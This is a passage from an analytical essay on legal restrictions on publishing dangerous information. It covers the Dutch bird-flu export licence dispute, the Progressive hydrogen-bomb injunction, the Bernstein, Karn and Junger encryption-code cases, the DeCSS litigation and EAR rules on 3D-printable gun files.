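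The court's reasoning makes the public domain exemption nearly useless to an author who is about to publish. The court treated the journal's interest in the paper as a sign that the findings were new. Journals want new findings, so almost any paper worth publishing would fail this test until it was published. The EAR avoid this problem by treating a manuscript as published when its author submits it for publication.

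The court's answer on basic research is easier to defend, though it depends on how one describes the work. The Dutch foreign ministry accepted that the overall objective might be general and fundamental, but argued that the individual experiments had practical objectives. Almost any laboratory project looks practical if one describes its steps separately, and so does mathematics, where a day's work may be trying to get a particular bound below a particular number.

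In 2015 the appeal court in Amsterdam annulled the 2013 judgment without deciding any of this. Fouchier had his licence and had published his paper, so a ruling could not improve his position, and the lower court should never have heard the case. In Arms Control Law's *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research* (2015), Koos van der Bruggen, a Dutch researcher on biosecurity policy, said the appeal court had avoided deciding both whether the research was basic and whether the government could demand a licence. He said that scientists and their lawyers generally assumed they still had to apply. Anyone who wanted a court to decide the point would have to sue before getting a licence. A month after the appeal judgment, in *Gain-of-Function Debate* (2015), he still described the legal basis as unclear.

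The licence did not keep any information from the public. Charatsis suggests that it served instead to hold the paper back while officials assessed the danger. That may have been worth doing once, but the European Society for Virology estimated that Dutch scientists alone publish about 100 manuscripts a year with information on listed pathogens, and few of those would get an international expert meeting. Van der Bruggen also noted that an author who published in a Dutch journal would formally need no licence, although readers abroad could get the paper within minutes.

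### The hydrogen-bomb article

In February 1979 the freelance writer Howard Morland finished an article for The Progressive, an American magazine, on how a hydrogen bomb works. The magazine asked the Department of Energy to check the article's accuracy. Officials replied that parts of it were secret and offered to help rewrite them. When the magazine refused, the government sued.

The government relied on the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, which controls "restricted data". The term covers all data concerning the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material, or the use of that material to produce energy. Data stay in the category until the government declassifies or removes them. The Act makes no exception for a writer who has never seen a secret document, so lawyers often call such data "born secret". The Congressional Research Service (2003) lists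 the Act, along with patent secrecy and export rules, as a federal control on privately generated information. The Act forbids anyone from disclosing restricted data with "reason to believe" that the data will be used to injure the United States or benefit a foreign nation.

The magazine argued that any diligent person could find the information in public sources. The government said that some of it was not public. It also claimed that it could restrict even public-domain information if, "when drawn together, synthesized and collated", the result threatened immediate, direct and irreparable harm. This is the aggregation argument, that a collection of public facts is not itself public.

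In *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979), Judge Robert Warren of the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin granted a preliminary injunction on 26 March against publication of a magazine article on the hydrogen bomb. He accepted that this was a prior restraint and knew of no earlier one like it. He did not think the article was a do-it-yourself guide, since a country would also need a large industry and many capable scientists to build the bomb. But he found that it could help a medium-sized nation "move faster" by steering it away from approaches that don't work. In terms of uplift, he found that the article could save a state time but would save an individual almost no time.

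Warren supported this with an example from the 1930s. French physicists working on nuclear chain reactions used an equation that did not fully account for the way each round of fission could set off more. By Warren's account, no nuclear physicist noticed the mistake for about a year, although the missing idea now seems elementary. Like the firm that lacked only technique C, these physicists were missing only one idea, which fits in one line of mathematics.

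In June the magazine asked Warren to lift the injunction, arguing that the secret was already public. Officials had declassified two government reports on hydrogen bombs by mistake, and the reports had been on the open shelves of the Los Alamos Scientific Library for several years. Both sides agreed that one report contained all three concepts the government considered essential. In his second opinion, also titled *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979), Warren held that the mistake had not put the reports in the public domain. He could not tell whether foreign scientists or agents had read them. Newspaper and magazine articles mentioned some of the concepts, but in his view only as speculation.

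The EAR's definition counts unclassified documents on a public library's shelves as published, without requiring proof that anyone read them. Warren asked how much a foreign weapons programme could have learned from what was already available. His question bears more directly on the danger, but he had to read secret affidavits to answer it, and even then he could not reach a conclusion about the library.

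The restraint lasted six months and nineteen days, according to *The H-Bomb Case*. The Free Speech Center's *United States v. Progressive Inc* reports that the government abandoned the case after other newspapers published the disputed information, and that The Progressive ran the article in November 1979. No appeals court ruled on whether the injunction was lawful, so the case is a weak precedent for later attempts to stop publication.

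### How public facts add up

Warren did not have to rely on aggregation alone, because he found that one of the three concepts had never appeared in the public literature. But the argument makes sense even where every fact is public. Suppose that the literature on some device contains 40 suggestions, that three of them are right, and that the device works only when someone combines those three. The number of possible combinations is

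40 × 39 × 38 / (3 × 2 × 1) = 9,880.

A beginner who tests one combination a day will need about 4,940 days on average, or thirteen and a half years. An expert who can immediately rule out 30 of the suggestions has only 10 × 9 × 8 / 6 = 120 combinations left and will need about two months. A note that names the right three contains only facts already in the library, but it saves the beginner more than thirteen years and the expert about two months.

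The example ignores that real researchers learn from partial success, so they would finish sooner than the calculation suggests and gain less from the note. But it also leaves out a benefit of a good article, which explains why the pieces fit together and so helps when something goes wrong.

Enemark makes a similar point about the bird-flu paper. Fouchier and two colleagues had said that people with bad intentions did not need their manuscript, because others had already published methods for creating similar viruses. Enemark answers that publication also gathers scattered information and packages it for readers, who might otherwise need a lot of time and skill to do this themselves. Drawing on Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's work on biological weapons, he also cautions that a team's organisation and management greatly affect whether it can use what it reads, and that a team cannot get these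 from a paper.

Both sides could cite Morland's success as evidence. The magazine could argue that if one freelance writer had worked out the design, a foreign government could hire someone to do the same. The government could reply that Morland was unusually skilled and that most readers would never have known which questions to ask. Which side was right depends on what the reader already knew. For an ordinary reader, the assembled article was much more useful than the separate facts. The difference was probably smaller for a state with its own nuclear physicists, although the physicist Hans Bethe told the court that he did not believe scientists outside the government's weapons programmes knew the concepts.

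Restrictions on aggregating public facts have no natural limit, however. Textbooks, review articles and encyclopedias all select and arrange known facts so that readers can do things they could not do before. If a government may restrict any compilation that saves a hostile reader time, it may restrict much of what teachers write. Warren's injunction avoided this problem only because it concerned the hydrogen bomb, for which Congress had passed a special statute. The EAR's definition of "published" has no rule for private compilations of published facts, and a model that combines such facts on request raises the same difficulty.

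### What publication proves

The end of the Progressive case shows that publication is good evidence that control has become futile, but not that the content is harmless. By November 1979, a court order could no longer keep the information from anyone, yet the article was no less useful to a foreign weapons programme than it had been in March.

How futile it is to control published information depends on how far it has spread. A result in a leading journal cannot be recalled, but a post that stayed on an obscure website for an afternoon may have had no readers, and a government that got it removed might still prevent some harm. The EAR treat both as published. They also let the person who holds a sensitive result end control by publishing it, provided that the result is unclassified and no contract or other law forbids publication.

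The case for the rule is still strong. Once a weapons programme can read a paper in any library, a licence requirement mostly burdens honest people. A lecturer would have to check her students' nationalities before discussing last month's journal, even though the foreign laboratory she was meant to guard against could subscribe to it. Exporters and prosecutors can also check whether something has been published, for instance by looking at a web page, but neither can easily measure how much a theorem would help a stranger.

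Judging papers one by one would probably produce many mistakes. A third of the American biosecurity board voted against publishing Fouchier's revised paper, even after months of debate among some of the best-qualified people in the world. A licensing officer with a stack of manuscripts would have less time and less knowledge. Refusing to publish also has drawbacks, because people who defend against a danger often need the dangerous finding. In February 2012 a meeting convened by the World Health Organization recommended publishing the research in full because it would help people watch for dangerous strains.

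The best argument for keeping the rule is that governments have better opportunities to act earlier. They can classify a project before it starts, or attach conditions to a grant, as the Air Force did with Roth's contract. For cases where officials are unsure, Enemark proposes a permit to send the full findings to a list of named scientists. This would have let influenza researchers use Fouchier's results without making them public, but somebody would have to choose the scientists, and a single leak would defeat the purpose. None of these measures covers a privately funded researcher who has signed no agreement and can post a result immediately.

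## The encryption cases: one cipher as paper, instructions and code

Until the 1970s, governments and armed forces did most of the serious work on cryptography. University researchers then took up the subject and wanted to publish, but nobody was sure whether the ITAR required them to get a licence first.

The National Academies' *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) describes one early dispute. An employee of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications for the US government, unofficially warned an engineers' association that a planned conference talk could violate export-control law. The speakers were Stanford researchers, including Martin Hellman, and their work related to public-key cryptography, which lets people exchange secret messages without first sharing a secret key. They consulted the university's lawyers, and the talk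 went ahead. The agency also imposed a secrecy order on a Wisconsin professor's patent application.

In 1978 President Carter's science adviser, Frank Press, asked the Justice Department whether the ITAR could lawfully restrict such work. The department's Office of Legal Counsel answered no in *Constitutionality Under the First Amendment of ITAR Restrictions on Public Cryptography*. It concluded that the licensing scheme violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech because it was a prior restraint on cryptographic ideas and lacked meaningful safeguards. The conclusion covered ideas that scientists and mathematicians had developed without government supervision or support.

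The opinion did not bind the courts, and the licensing rules stayed in place. In the 1990s, officials argued that the opinion did not apply to software because a program that encrypts messages is a product, not just information about one.

### How a hash function becomes a cipher

Daniel Bernstein was a graduate student in mathematics at Berkeley when he devised the cipher Snuffle. Its main component is a one-way hash function, which turns an input of any length into a short, fixed-length output that nobody can feasibly reverse. Programmers use hash functions in digital signatures and to check that a file has arrived intact. The ITAR controlled encryption but not one-way hash functions. Bernstein considered this distinction absurd, and he designed Snuffle partly to show how easily a programmer could turn a hash function into a cipher.

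The basic idea takes one line of mathematics. The repeating-key cipher is weak because its shifts start again after a few letters, but a good hash function can supply shifts with no usable pattern. Number the letters from A = 0 to Z = 25. Let k be a secret key, i a letter's position in the message, and H a hash function whose output is a number from 0 to 25. To encrypt the letter mᵢ, the sender computes

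cᵢ = mᵢ + H(k, i) (mod 26),

where "mod 26" means that the count goes back to A after Z. The receiver knows k, so she can run the same hash function and subtract:

mᵢ = cᵢ − H(k, i) (mod 26).

A toy hash function is H(k, i) = (k + i)³ mod 26, with the key k = 7. For positions 1, 2 and 3, the cubes are 8³ = 512, 9³ = 729 and 10³ = 1,000, which leave remainders of 18, 1 and 12 when divided by 26. Shifting C by 18, A by 1 and T by 12 turns CAT into UBF.

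All the cipher's security comes from the hash function H, since the rest is addition. Cubing is a very weak hash function, and an eavesdropper could try all 26 keys in a few minutes. With a strong hash function and a long key, even someone who has guessed part of the message, and so knows some of the shifts, cannot find the key or predict the other shifts.

Bernstein's later *Salsa20 specification* defines a cipher on this plan that hashes the key together with a block number and another number, called a nonce. The original Snuffle was more complicated. An excerpt in the court record shows it adding the key to what appears to be a running record of the text and calling the hash function again after every 32 characters.

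The code that Bernstein submitted to the government consisted of two short programs, one to encrypt and one to decrypt. It left out the hash function, so it could not encrypt anything by itself. In August 1997 someone with a British university address posted both programs to a mailing list. *snuffle.c* (Back, 1997) gives their length as 64 lines each and notes that they also need Snefru, a hash function.

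In *Commodity Jurisdiction appeal for snuffle 5.0 software*, Bernstein (1993) told the State Department that any ability to keep secrets came from the hash function, and that his code was only a way of using it. "The instructions are not the technology," he wrote. He also foresaw no military or commercial use of Snuffle by anyone who did not already have such technology.

This argument about the baseline is only partly convincing. Someone who has a strong hash function but has never thought of encrypting with it lacks only that idea, and Snuffle supplies it. But a cryptographer could easily find the idea, and a programmer who wanted a cipher could get a different one from a book, so the uplift was probably small for both.

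### How the State Department sorted the pieces

In June 1992, before he published, Bernstein sent the State Department the two programs and an academic paper on the method, and asked whether the ITAR controlled them. Judge Patel (1996), in *Bernstein v. United States Department of State*, gives the fullest account of what followed.

In August 1992 the department classified the programs as a defense article. It described Snuffle as a "stand-alone cryptographic algorithm" that was not part of a finished software product. It also told Bernstein that a commercial product containing Snuffle might fall outside its control. An exporter could therefore face stricter rules for the algorithm alone than for a ready-to-use program containing it.

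The reply left the paper's status unclear. In July 1993 Bernstein asked again, this time about five separate items: the paper, the two programs, an English description of how to use Snuffle, and English instructions for programming a computer to use it. Robinson (1993), who directed the office responsible, answered that all five contained "cryptographic source code" and were defense articles, which was plainly wrong about the paper.

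Bernstein sued. On 29 June 1995, nearly three years after his first request, the department told him that only the two programs were defense articles. It now classed the two English texts as technical data and said that the paper did not appear to be technical data either. In July 1996 it confirmed that the ITAR did not cover the paper. It added that Bernstein could publish or teach the English texts but would need a licence to export them if the purpose was to help a foreign person operate encryption software.

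| Form of Snuffle | State Department's position by July 1996 | What a foreign programmer would still have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Paper with analysis and equations | Not controlled | Write the program and add a hash function |
| Description and instructions in English | Technical data: free to publish or teach, but not to export as help for a foreign user | Turn the sentences into code and add a hash function |
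| Source code | Defense article: needs a licence for export | Add a hash function and compile |

The department's final position roughly followed the distinction between abstract formal content and operational content. The department left the mathematics unrestricted, restricted the code, and judged the texts in between by the exporter's purpose, much as *Edler* had done. But the items differed little in how much work they left for a programmer. The English instructions were almost a word-for-word translation of the source code, so a competent programmer could have turned them back into 64 lines of C, and could probably have done the same from the paper in a little more time. Each item also needed a hash function, which the government let anyone export.

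### The book and the disk

While Bernstein waited, an engineer named Philip Karn tested the same rules with a published book, Bruce Schneier's *Applied Cryptography*, which includes printed source code for several ciphers. In March 1994 the State Department told Karn that the ITAR did not control the book. A week later he asked about a disk containing only that source code, and the department classified the disk as a defense article.

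Karn appealed twice within the department. He argued that the code was in the public domain, but the State Department (1994) replied that the public-domain exemption applied only to technical data, not to encryption software. The State Department (1995) then said it controlled the disk because the software "can function to encrypt communications", not because it contained information. Officials dismissed the Justice Department's earlier opinions as irrelevant because they concerned technical data. In one of them, *Revised Proposed International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR)* (1984), the Office of Legal Counsel had said it could not conceive of a constitutional way to restrict exports of information once it was in the public domain.

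Karn then sued and lost. Judge Richey (1996), in *Karn v. US Dept. of State*, held that the Arms Export Control Act barred him from reviewing the department's classification of the disk. He could still consider whether the rule was constitutional, and for that purpose he assumed that the First Amendment protected the source code.

Richey applied a test from *United States v. O'Brien* (1968), in which the Supreme Court upheld a conviction for burning a draft card. Under that test, a rule that restricts speech only incidentally is valid if it meets four conditions:

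- The government has the power to make the rule.
- The rule furthers an important interest.
- That interest has nothing to do with suppressing expression.
- The rule restricts speech no more than the interest requires.

The test is much easier for the government to pass than the one for prior restraints. Richey thought it applied because officials wanted to stop foreign intelligence targets from hiding their messages and did not object to any idea on the disk. The Justice Department had rejected the same test for the ITAR's technical-data rules in its 1978 opinion, reasoning that those rules were aimed at communication.

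Karn argued that restricting the disk achieved nothing, because people abroad could already get the ciphers from the book or the internet, and the NSA could break some of them anyway. He was claiming, in effect, that the disk gave foreign targets no uplift. Richey regarded this as a disagreement with the President's foreign policy and refused to examine it or to inquire into the actual injury to national security. He did observe that without the restriction, foreign intelligence targets would have more encryption products to choose from.

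Richey compared the book with the disk only once, in answering Karn's complaint that treating them differently was irrational. He rejected the complaint because Karn had conceded that using the printed code took more time and effort.

Suppose the printed code fills 100 pages, and a typist needs half an hour per page, including corrections. A foreign intelligence service could type it all in 50 hours and then copy the files as often as it liked, so having the disk would help it almost not at all. But very few ordinary users would spend 50 hours typing, and the NSA presumably cared about how many people's messages it could no longer read. Distinguishing between book and disk therefore makes sense as a way to slow mass adoption, but not as a way to keep a cipher from a capable state.

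On appeal, Karn's lawyers made a different comparison, arguing that the book was far more useful than the disk because it explained how the ciphers worked and how to apply them. This is plausible for someone designing a new system, who would need to choose a cipher and avoid mistakes, but a person who only wants to encrypt a file would rather have the disk.

The appeal ended without a ruling on these points. While it was pending, the government moved most encryption from the State Department's list to the Commerce Department's, and the appeals court sent the case back. Karn applied again under the new rules. The Commerce Department told him in its *Commodity Classification Request for Contents of Computer Diskette* that the disk was still controlled.

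### Code as speech, and a new set of rules

In April 1996, three weeks after Richey's decision, Judge Marilyn Hall Patel of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California analysed source code differently, holding in *Bernstein v. United States Department of State* that it was speech. The government had argued that an English description of a cipher informs the mind, whereas source code lets someone encrypt. Patel replied that recipes and do-it-yourself manuals also let people do things, and that a player-piano roll is protected as music even though it directs the instrument and not a musician. She thought that, under the government's view, speech would lose protection as it became more useful.

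In December Patel ruled that the ITAR's licensing requirements for encryption software were an unlawful prior restraint. She also found the technical-data exemption for principles "commonly taught" in schools too vague, but the ITAR still contain it.

By then the rules had begun to change. In November 1996 President Clinton ordered that control over nonmilitary encryption exports be transferred to the Commerce Department. As the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California (1997) recounts, his order required officials to control encryption software because of its "functional capacity", not any informational value. Under the order, exporters also could not escape the rules by proving that similar products were already available abroad.

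Under the new rules, the EAR's usual exclusions for published information, fundamental research and teaching did not apply to encryption software, though they apparently still applied to encryption "technology" as the EAR uses the term. Patel called the note that exempted source code in printed books but not on disks "somewhat baffling". She struck down the new rules as well, and the government appealed.

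### The Ninth Circuit's reasoning

The appeal produced the most detailed judicial discussion of encryption source code. On 6 May 1999, the court ruled two to one for Bernstein in *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (Fletcher, Bright and Nelson, 1999). Judge Betty Fletcher wrote for the majority.

Bernstein had not applied for a licence, so he first had to show that he could challenge the licensing scheme itself. Under an earlier Supreme Court case about permits for newspaper racks, he could do so if officials had broad power to favour some speakers over others and the rules were closely enough connected to expression. He easily met the first condition, because officials could refuse a licence whenever an export might be inconsistent with "U.S. national security and foreign policy interests", and the rules gave no further guidance. Fletcher considered that little better than no limit. It didn't matter whether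 officials had abused their power, since a cryptographer who needs a favourable decision may keep quiet anyway.

The second condition depended on what source code is. A computer can run it only after a program called a compiler translates it into object code. Programmers write source code partly so that other people can read it, and Fletcher found that cryptographers use it to state their ideas precisely and to let colleagues test them.

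One of Bernstein's witnesses, the MIT professor Harold Abelson, illustrated the point with square roots. A mathematician can define the square root of X as the number Y for which Y × Y = X, but this definition doesn't include a way to find Y. An ancient method finds it by starting with a guess g and repeatedly replacing g with the average of g and X/g. For the square root of 2, a first guess of 1 leads to 1.5, then about 1.4167, and then 1.414216, which is correct to five decimal places. Abelson then wrote the same method as a short computer program.

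Abelson meant to show that code communicates "how to" knowledge, and Fletcher cited him for that point. The same evidence could also support a case for control, because "how to" knowledge is what an adversary wants. A program that teaches its method more clearly has a better claim to be speech, but it may also give more help to a reader who lacked the method.

Fletcher compared source code to mathematicians' equations and economists' graphs. She had no doubt that courts would treat a licence requirement for publishing equations as a prior restraint. The government could not defend such a rule by pointing out that people can express their ideas in other ways. She noted that Adam Smith wrote *The Wealth of Nations* without equations, but that would not let officials review economics papers that contain them.

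Snuffle suited this comparison unusually well because, as submitted, it lacked a hash function and was not ready to compile, so it explained how to build a cipher but was not a working one. A complete encryption program would have been a harder case. Fletcher's reasoning still covers such a program when cryptographers use its source code to communicate, but she did not hold that all software is expressive, and wrote that much of it "surely is not".

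#### "One drop" of functionality

The government hardly disputed that cryptographers use source code to express ideas, but it argued that code differs from a blueprint or a recipe because it can control a computer without conveying information to the user. It said the rules targeted this function and so did not raise a First Amendment problem.

The first of Fletcher's two answers was that source code does not control a computer directly, since someone has to compile it. This answer is weak, because compiling a finished program may take only a few keystrokes. Patel had also ruled for Bernstein, but called his claim that source code on paper was not functional at all "specious."

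In her second, stronger answer, she wrote that if the government were right, even "one drop" of direct functionality would destroy all the protection a text otherwise had. Computers would soon respond to spoken commands, she argued, and that could not be a reason to let the government license speech. Coding agents now carry out typed requests in ordinary English, and one could probably produce a working version of Snuffle from Bernstein's English instructions. A rule that removed protection from any text a computer can act on would therefore cover far more writing today than it would have in 1999.

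The government also described the EAR as a general law that affected speech only incidentally, like a rule requiring building permits. A city might delay a permit for a newspaper's printing plant, but it would rarely have the opportunity. Fletcher found the comparison unpersuasive because the encryption rules applied to source code by name and regularly required cryptographers to submit their work to officials.

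#### The missing safeguards

Even a prior restraint can be lawful if the procedure is strict enough. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about film censorship, the Supreme Court set out three requirements:

1. The restraint lasts only for a short and definite time.
2. The speaker can get a prompt decision from a court.
3. The censor has to go to court to suppress the speech, and has to prove the case there.

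The encryption rules failed the first two requirements. Officials had 90 days to decide on an application or refer it to the President, but the President had no deadline. A rejected applicant could appeal only within the Commerce Department, which had to answer within "a reasonable time". Courts could not review the department's decision. Judges disagreed about whether the third requirement applied to every licensing scheme, and Fletcher did not need to decide.

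Bernstein's experience under the earlier ITAR rules shows why deadlines matter. He was a graduate student when he filed an appeal within the State Department in September 1993. The appeal was still pending in April 1996, by which time he had finished his doctorate and changed jobs.

The government could also have argued that publishing Snuffle would directly and imminently endanger national security. The Supreme Court has suggested that the state may stop a publication on that ground, and Judge Warren relied on that idea when he blocked the hydrogen-bomb article in 1979. The government did not make that argument, so the Ninth Circuit had no reason to ask how much harm Snuffle might do.

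#### Object code and the dissent

In a footnote, Fletcher declined to say whether the same protection extends to object code, because Bernstein's case did not involve any object code and the record contained nothing about its expressive uses. She did decide that the English instructions were protected, since they translated the source code into ordinary language and so had, if anything, a better claim than the source code itself.

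Her ruling still affected object code. Patel's order had covered encryption software, devices and technology together. Fletcher assumed the Commerce Department would have made separate rules for object code and hardware if it had known it could not license source code. But separating them would have required the judges to rewrite the regulations line by line. They refused to do this and upheld the whole order, including parts they had found no constitutional reason to support.

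Judge Thomas Nelson dissented. He accepted that academics sometimes use source code to discuss ideas, but he thought its basic purpose was to control computers. Most people who receive encryption code want to protect their messages, he wrote, and few can read it. He therefore considered exporting the code to be conduct, and he thought its occasional expressive use did not entitle Bernstein to challenge the whole scheme. Nelson would still have let Bernstein argue that the rules were unconstitutional as applied to his own academic work.

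Nelson was probably right about most users. Fletcher replied that the government had put no evidence of this into the record, while Bernstein had submitted many statements from cryptographers and programmers. The answer also depends on which group one counts, because expression is the normal use among researchers who exchange code to criticise it but rare among all the people who download an encryption program. Judge Bright joined Fletcher but saw merit in both positions, and suggested that the Supreme Court might take the case.

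### Junger and the burden of proof

Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on the website for his course on computers and the law. The Commerce Department decided that four of his five programs were controlled encryption software. It allowed him to export a printed textbook chapter containing encryption code but said an electronic copy would need a licence if it contained controlled software. A trial judge ruled against him in 1998, finding that the code was more functional than expressive.

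The Sixth Circuit reversed that decision in April 2000. Chief Judge Martin (2000), in *Junger v. Daley*, compared source code to a musical score, which most people cannot read but musicians use to communicate. He held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. He wrote that the code's function still matters later, when a court decides whether the government has a good enough reason to restrict it.

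At that stage Martin expected evidence. Like Richey, he relied on *O'Brien*, but he combined it with a later Supreme Court decision that requires the government to show that the harms are "real, not merely conjectural" and that its rule will reduce them directly and materially. Richey had refused to consider whether foreigners could already get Karn's ciphers. That question would be hard to avoid under Martin's version of the test, because a rule can do little to reduce the harm from a cipher that foreigners can already get.

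Martin accepted that national security can sometimes justify restricting speech, and he found that the record did not settle whether it did so here. Because the Commerce Department had changed its rules while the case was pending, he sent it back to the trial court, which first had to decide whether Junger could challenge the new rules.

### The rules after the cases

The government asked the Ninth Circuit to rehear the case, and the court agreed, according to AJR's *First Amendment Watch*. The panel's decision then no longer had legal force, according to a note in *Big Win in Junger Encryption/Speech Case* (2000). Lawyers can still cite Fletcher's reasoning as persuasive, but it binds no court. *Junger* remains a federal appeals court's holding that source code is protected speech. The Supreme Court never decided any of the three cases, and later courts had to work out for themselves how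 to treat code that a machine can run.

The government relaxed the encryption rules in January 2000, before any final judgment forced it to. In 2012, the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) still covered published encryption source code in electronic form, but a licence exception allowed people to export it after notifying the government. If the source code met the conditions of that exception, the matching object code was not subject to the EAR at all, provided it was also public. The rules therefore restricted runnable code less than the source code people could read, although the government had for years justified its controls by what software does.

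BIS has since removed published encryption source code from the EAR as well. Since 2021, people who publish such code have had to notify the government only if it uses non-standard cryptography, roughly methods that no recognised standards body has adopted and nobody has otherwise published. A student with a new cipher can now post the paper, the instructions and the code after sending the government at most an email. Unpublished encryption software can still need a licence.

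### What the judges did not measure

No judge in these cases compared what a foreign army or intelligence service could do with and without the disputed text, though the judges had some relevant claims to start from. Bernstein claimed that Snuffle would be useful only to people who already had a strong hash function, and Karn claimed that his disk added nothing to the book. On the other side, an NSA official had stated that the spread of encryption products would make foreign communications harder to read. A court could have asked cryptographers how long a competent foreign team would need to build an equally strong cipher from public sources.

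How much work the code would save an adversary would not have changed the result in *Bernstein* or *Karn*. Even if Snuffle had saved a hostile army five years of work, the licensing scheme would still have lacked deadlines and judicial review, so Fletcher's reasoning would still have favoured Bernstein unless the government had tried to prove an immediate danger. Richey would have ruled for the government even if Karn's disk had saved nobody an hour, because he left the question of harm to the President.

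Congress could have met most of Fletcher's procedural objections by giving officials 30 days to decide, setting narrow grounds for refusal and letting applicants go straight to court. The scheme might then have survived her objections, but officials could still have lawfully required licences for harmless ciphers while missing a dangerous idea in a printed book. Only Martin's demand for evidence of real harm would have exposed that problem, and he sent *Junger* back before any court had applied that demand to the code.

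## Files that a machine can carry out

Snuffle, as Bernstein submitted it, could not encrypt anything until a programmer had added a hash function and compiled it. Later disputes involved files that almost anyone could run. A natural test for such files is executability, meaning whether a machine can turn the text into an effect without anyone having to understand it. A person can run a program without understanding any of its code, whereas a cook has to read the recipe.

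The test appeals to people worried about uplift because a file that can be used without understanding it spares its user the skill that a would-be wrongdoer often lacks. It is also fairly easy to apply, since an official can run the file on the machine and see what happens. But a file can run perfectly and still only do what its user could already do another way.

### The DVD program

In the late 1990s film studios encrypted their DVDs with a system called CSS. Licensed players held the keys and would show a film but not copy it. In September 1999 the Norwegian teenager Jon Johansen and two people he had met online worked out the keys from a licensed player. Johansen then wrote DeCSS, a program that decrypts a DVD and saves its files. He apparently wanted to watch DVDs on Linux, an operating system that had no licensed player. He posted only the object code, but within months the source code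 was online too.

Eric Corley, who published a magazine for hackers, put an article about DeCSS on his website that November. He included both forms of the code because his readers expected to see the evidence, and he linked to other sites that had it. Eight studios sued under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, a 1998 law that bans trafficking in tools designed to get around such protections. The trial judge, Lewis Kaplan, ordered Corley not to post the program or knowingly link to it. The Second Circuit upheld the order in *Universal City Studios, Inc. v. Corley* (2001), in an opinion by Judge Newman.

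Newman agreed with Corley that code can be speech. He observed that someone could write a novel in the 1s and 0s of object code, and the Constitution would protect it as it protects a novel in English. But he rejected Corley's comparison of a program with a blueprint or a recipe, because those produce nothing without "human comprehension of its content, human decision-making, and human action", whereas a program may need only a click. He therefore treated DeCSS as having an expressive part that informs people and a functional part that directs a computer.

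This division determined how strong the government's reasons had to be. A law aimed at what speech tells people must serve a compelling interest by the least restrictive means. Newman found that the Act was aimed only at what DeCSS makes a computer do, and compared it to a ban on skeleton keys, some of which carry a slogan. He therefore applied intermediate scrutiny, which is similar to the *O'Brien* test that Richey had used for Karn's disk. Protecting films from unauthorised access was a substantial interest, so the remaining question was whether the order burdened "substantially more speech than is necessary". Corley lost because he had suggested no way to let programmers discuss the code while keeping the program from spreading, even though the government could have prosecuted the people who used DeCSS instead.

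One commentator had objected that code does nothing until somebody runs it, so functionality is only a proxy for harm. Kaplan, whom the Second Circuit quoted at length, agreed that it was a proxy but defended using it. Every recipient of DeCSS could copy both the films and the program, and plenty of people enjoy bypassing security measures, so he thought it rational to assume that someone would use it. These are good reasons, but they concern how easily the program spreads and how many people want it, rather than whether it is executable. A program that runs on only one rare machine is just as executable, but few people could use it. Hundreds of other websites also posted DeCSS around the same time, and some refused to remove it, so taking down Corley's copy can't have made much difference to a determined film copier.

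The ban on links shows how fine the distinctions can get. Newman read it as covering hyperlinks, which put the program one click away. In a footnote, he calculated that a plain-text address would be four clicks away, since the reader has to select, copy and paste it, then press enter.

#### When a person acts as the machine

In an earlier case, *Vartuli* (2000), the Second Circuit had considered a program called Recurrence, which told users when to buy and sell currency futures. The sellers told customers to follow its signals "with no second-guessing". The court recalled in *Corley* that it had refused to protect signals used this way because they bypassed the customer's mind. The signals were in words and might have been speech to a customer who treated them as advice.

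*Vartuli* does not fit easily with what Newman wrote about recipes, because a nervous beginner follows a recipe much as those customers followed Recurrence. The case suggests that how much thought the user has to contribute matters more than whether a person or a machine performs the steps. On that view, sufficiently complete English instructions could be nearly as operational as a program.

### A program inside a prime number

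Every computer file is already a number. Computers store text as bytes, which are numbers from 0 to 255, and one can read a row of bytes as the digits of a single number in base 256. The letter A is byte 65. If a file contains an A followed by one spare byte b, the whole file is the number

65 × 256 + b = 16,640 + b.

With b = 9 this gives 16,649, which is prime. A program that reads only the first byte will still find the letter A.

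In March 2001, while Corley's appeal was pending, Phil Carmody found a prime number that encodes a program for decrypting DVDs. He compressed the program's source code, read the compressed file as a number k, and looked for primes of the form k × 256² + b. Here b fills two extra bytes at the end of the file, which the unpacking software ignores. The prime he found has 1,401 digits. Roughly one in every ln N numbers near N is prime, or about one in 3,200 at this size, so the 65,536 possible values of the two bytes should give about 20 primes.

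Carmody then added more spare bytes and found a longer prime, with 1,905 digits. It was large enough for a public list of the biggest primes proved by a certain general method, so mathematicians had a reason unrelated to DVDs to publish it.

"This number is prime" is a theorem of pure number theory, whatever the number encodes. Carmody's method could encode a poem just as well, so an exemption for mathematical notation would cover every file. But a ban on the program in any notation would have to include certain whole numbers. Newman's imaginary novel is the opposite case, ordinary prose that looks like machine code.

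Someone who finds the prime in a list of primes learns nothing about DVDs from it, but if they are told that it is a compressed file, they can unpack the source code in about a minute. Most of the uplift therefore comes from one sentence explaining what the number is, even though that sentence contains no code or mathematics.

### Gun files "ready for insertion"

For firearms, the EAR explicitly use a version of the executability test. Posting information on a public website normally takes it out of the regulations. Under the eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published*, however, files for producing a firearm, or its frame or receiver, stay controlled after posting if they are "ready for insertion" into a 3D printer, a computer-controlled machine tool or other equipment that makes the part from them. The State Department controlled such files until May 2021, when a court injunction ended and the Commerce Department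 took over, according to the Federal Register (2021).

The exception could be easy to avoid if it covered only files in a machine's own format. *The Commerce Department Could Hold the Key*, by the gun control advocacy group Everytown, repeats several states' argument that the rule is too narrow because common software can convert other files into that format. BIS's *FAQs for the Commerce Categories I-III (final rule)* (2021) also counts a design file if software can convert it with "no or minimal additional information or manipulation" from the operator. That answers most of the objection, but the wording appears only in guidance, and BIS does not say how much manipulation is minimal.

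BIS also continues to control these files after publication, however often people have downloaded them, and each person who wants to repost one needs a separate licence. The agency's policy is to refuse these licences because a public post reaches embargoed countries. Posting without a licence can bring up to 20 years in prison. These rules cannot recall copies that are already abroad, but they may keep the files off the well-known websites where a casual user would look first.

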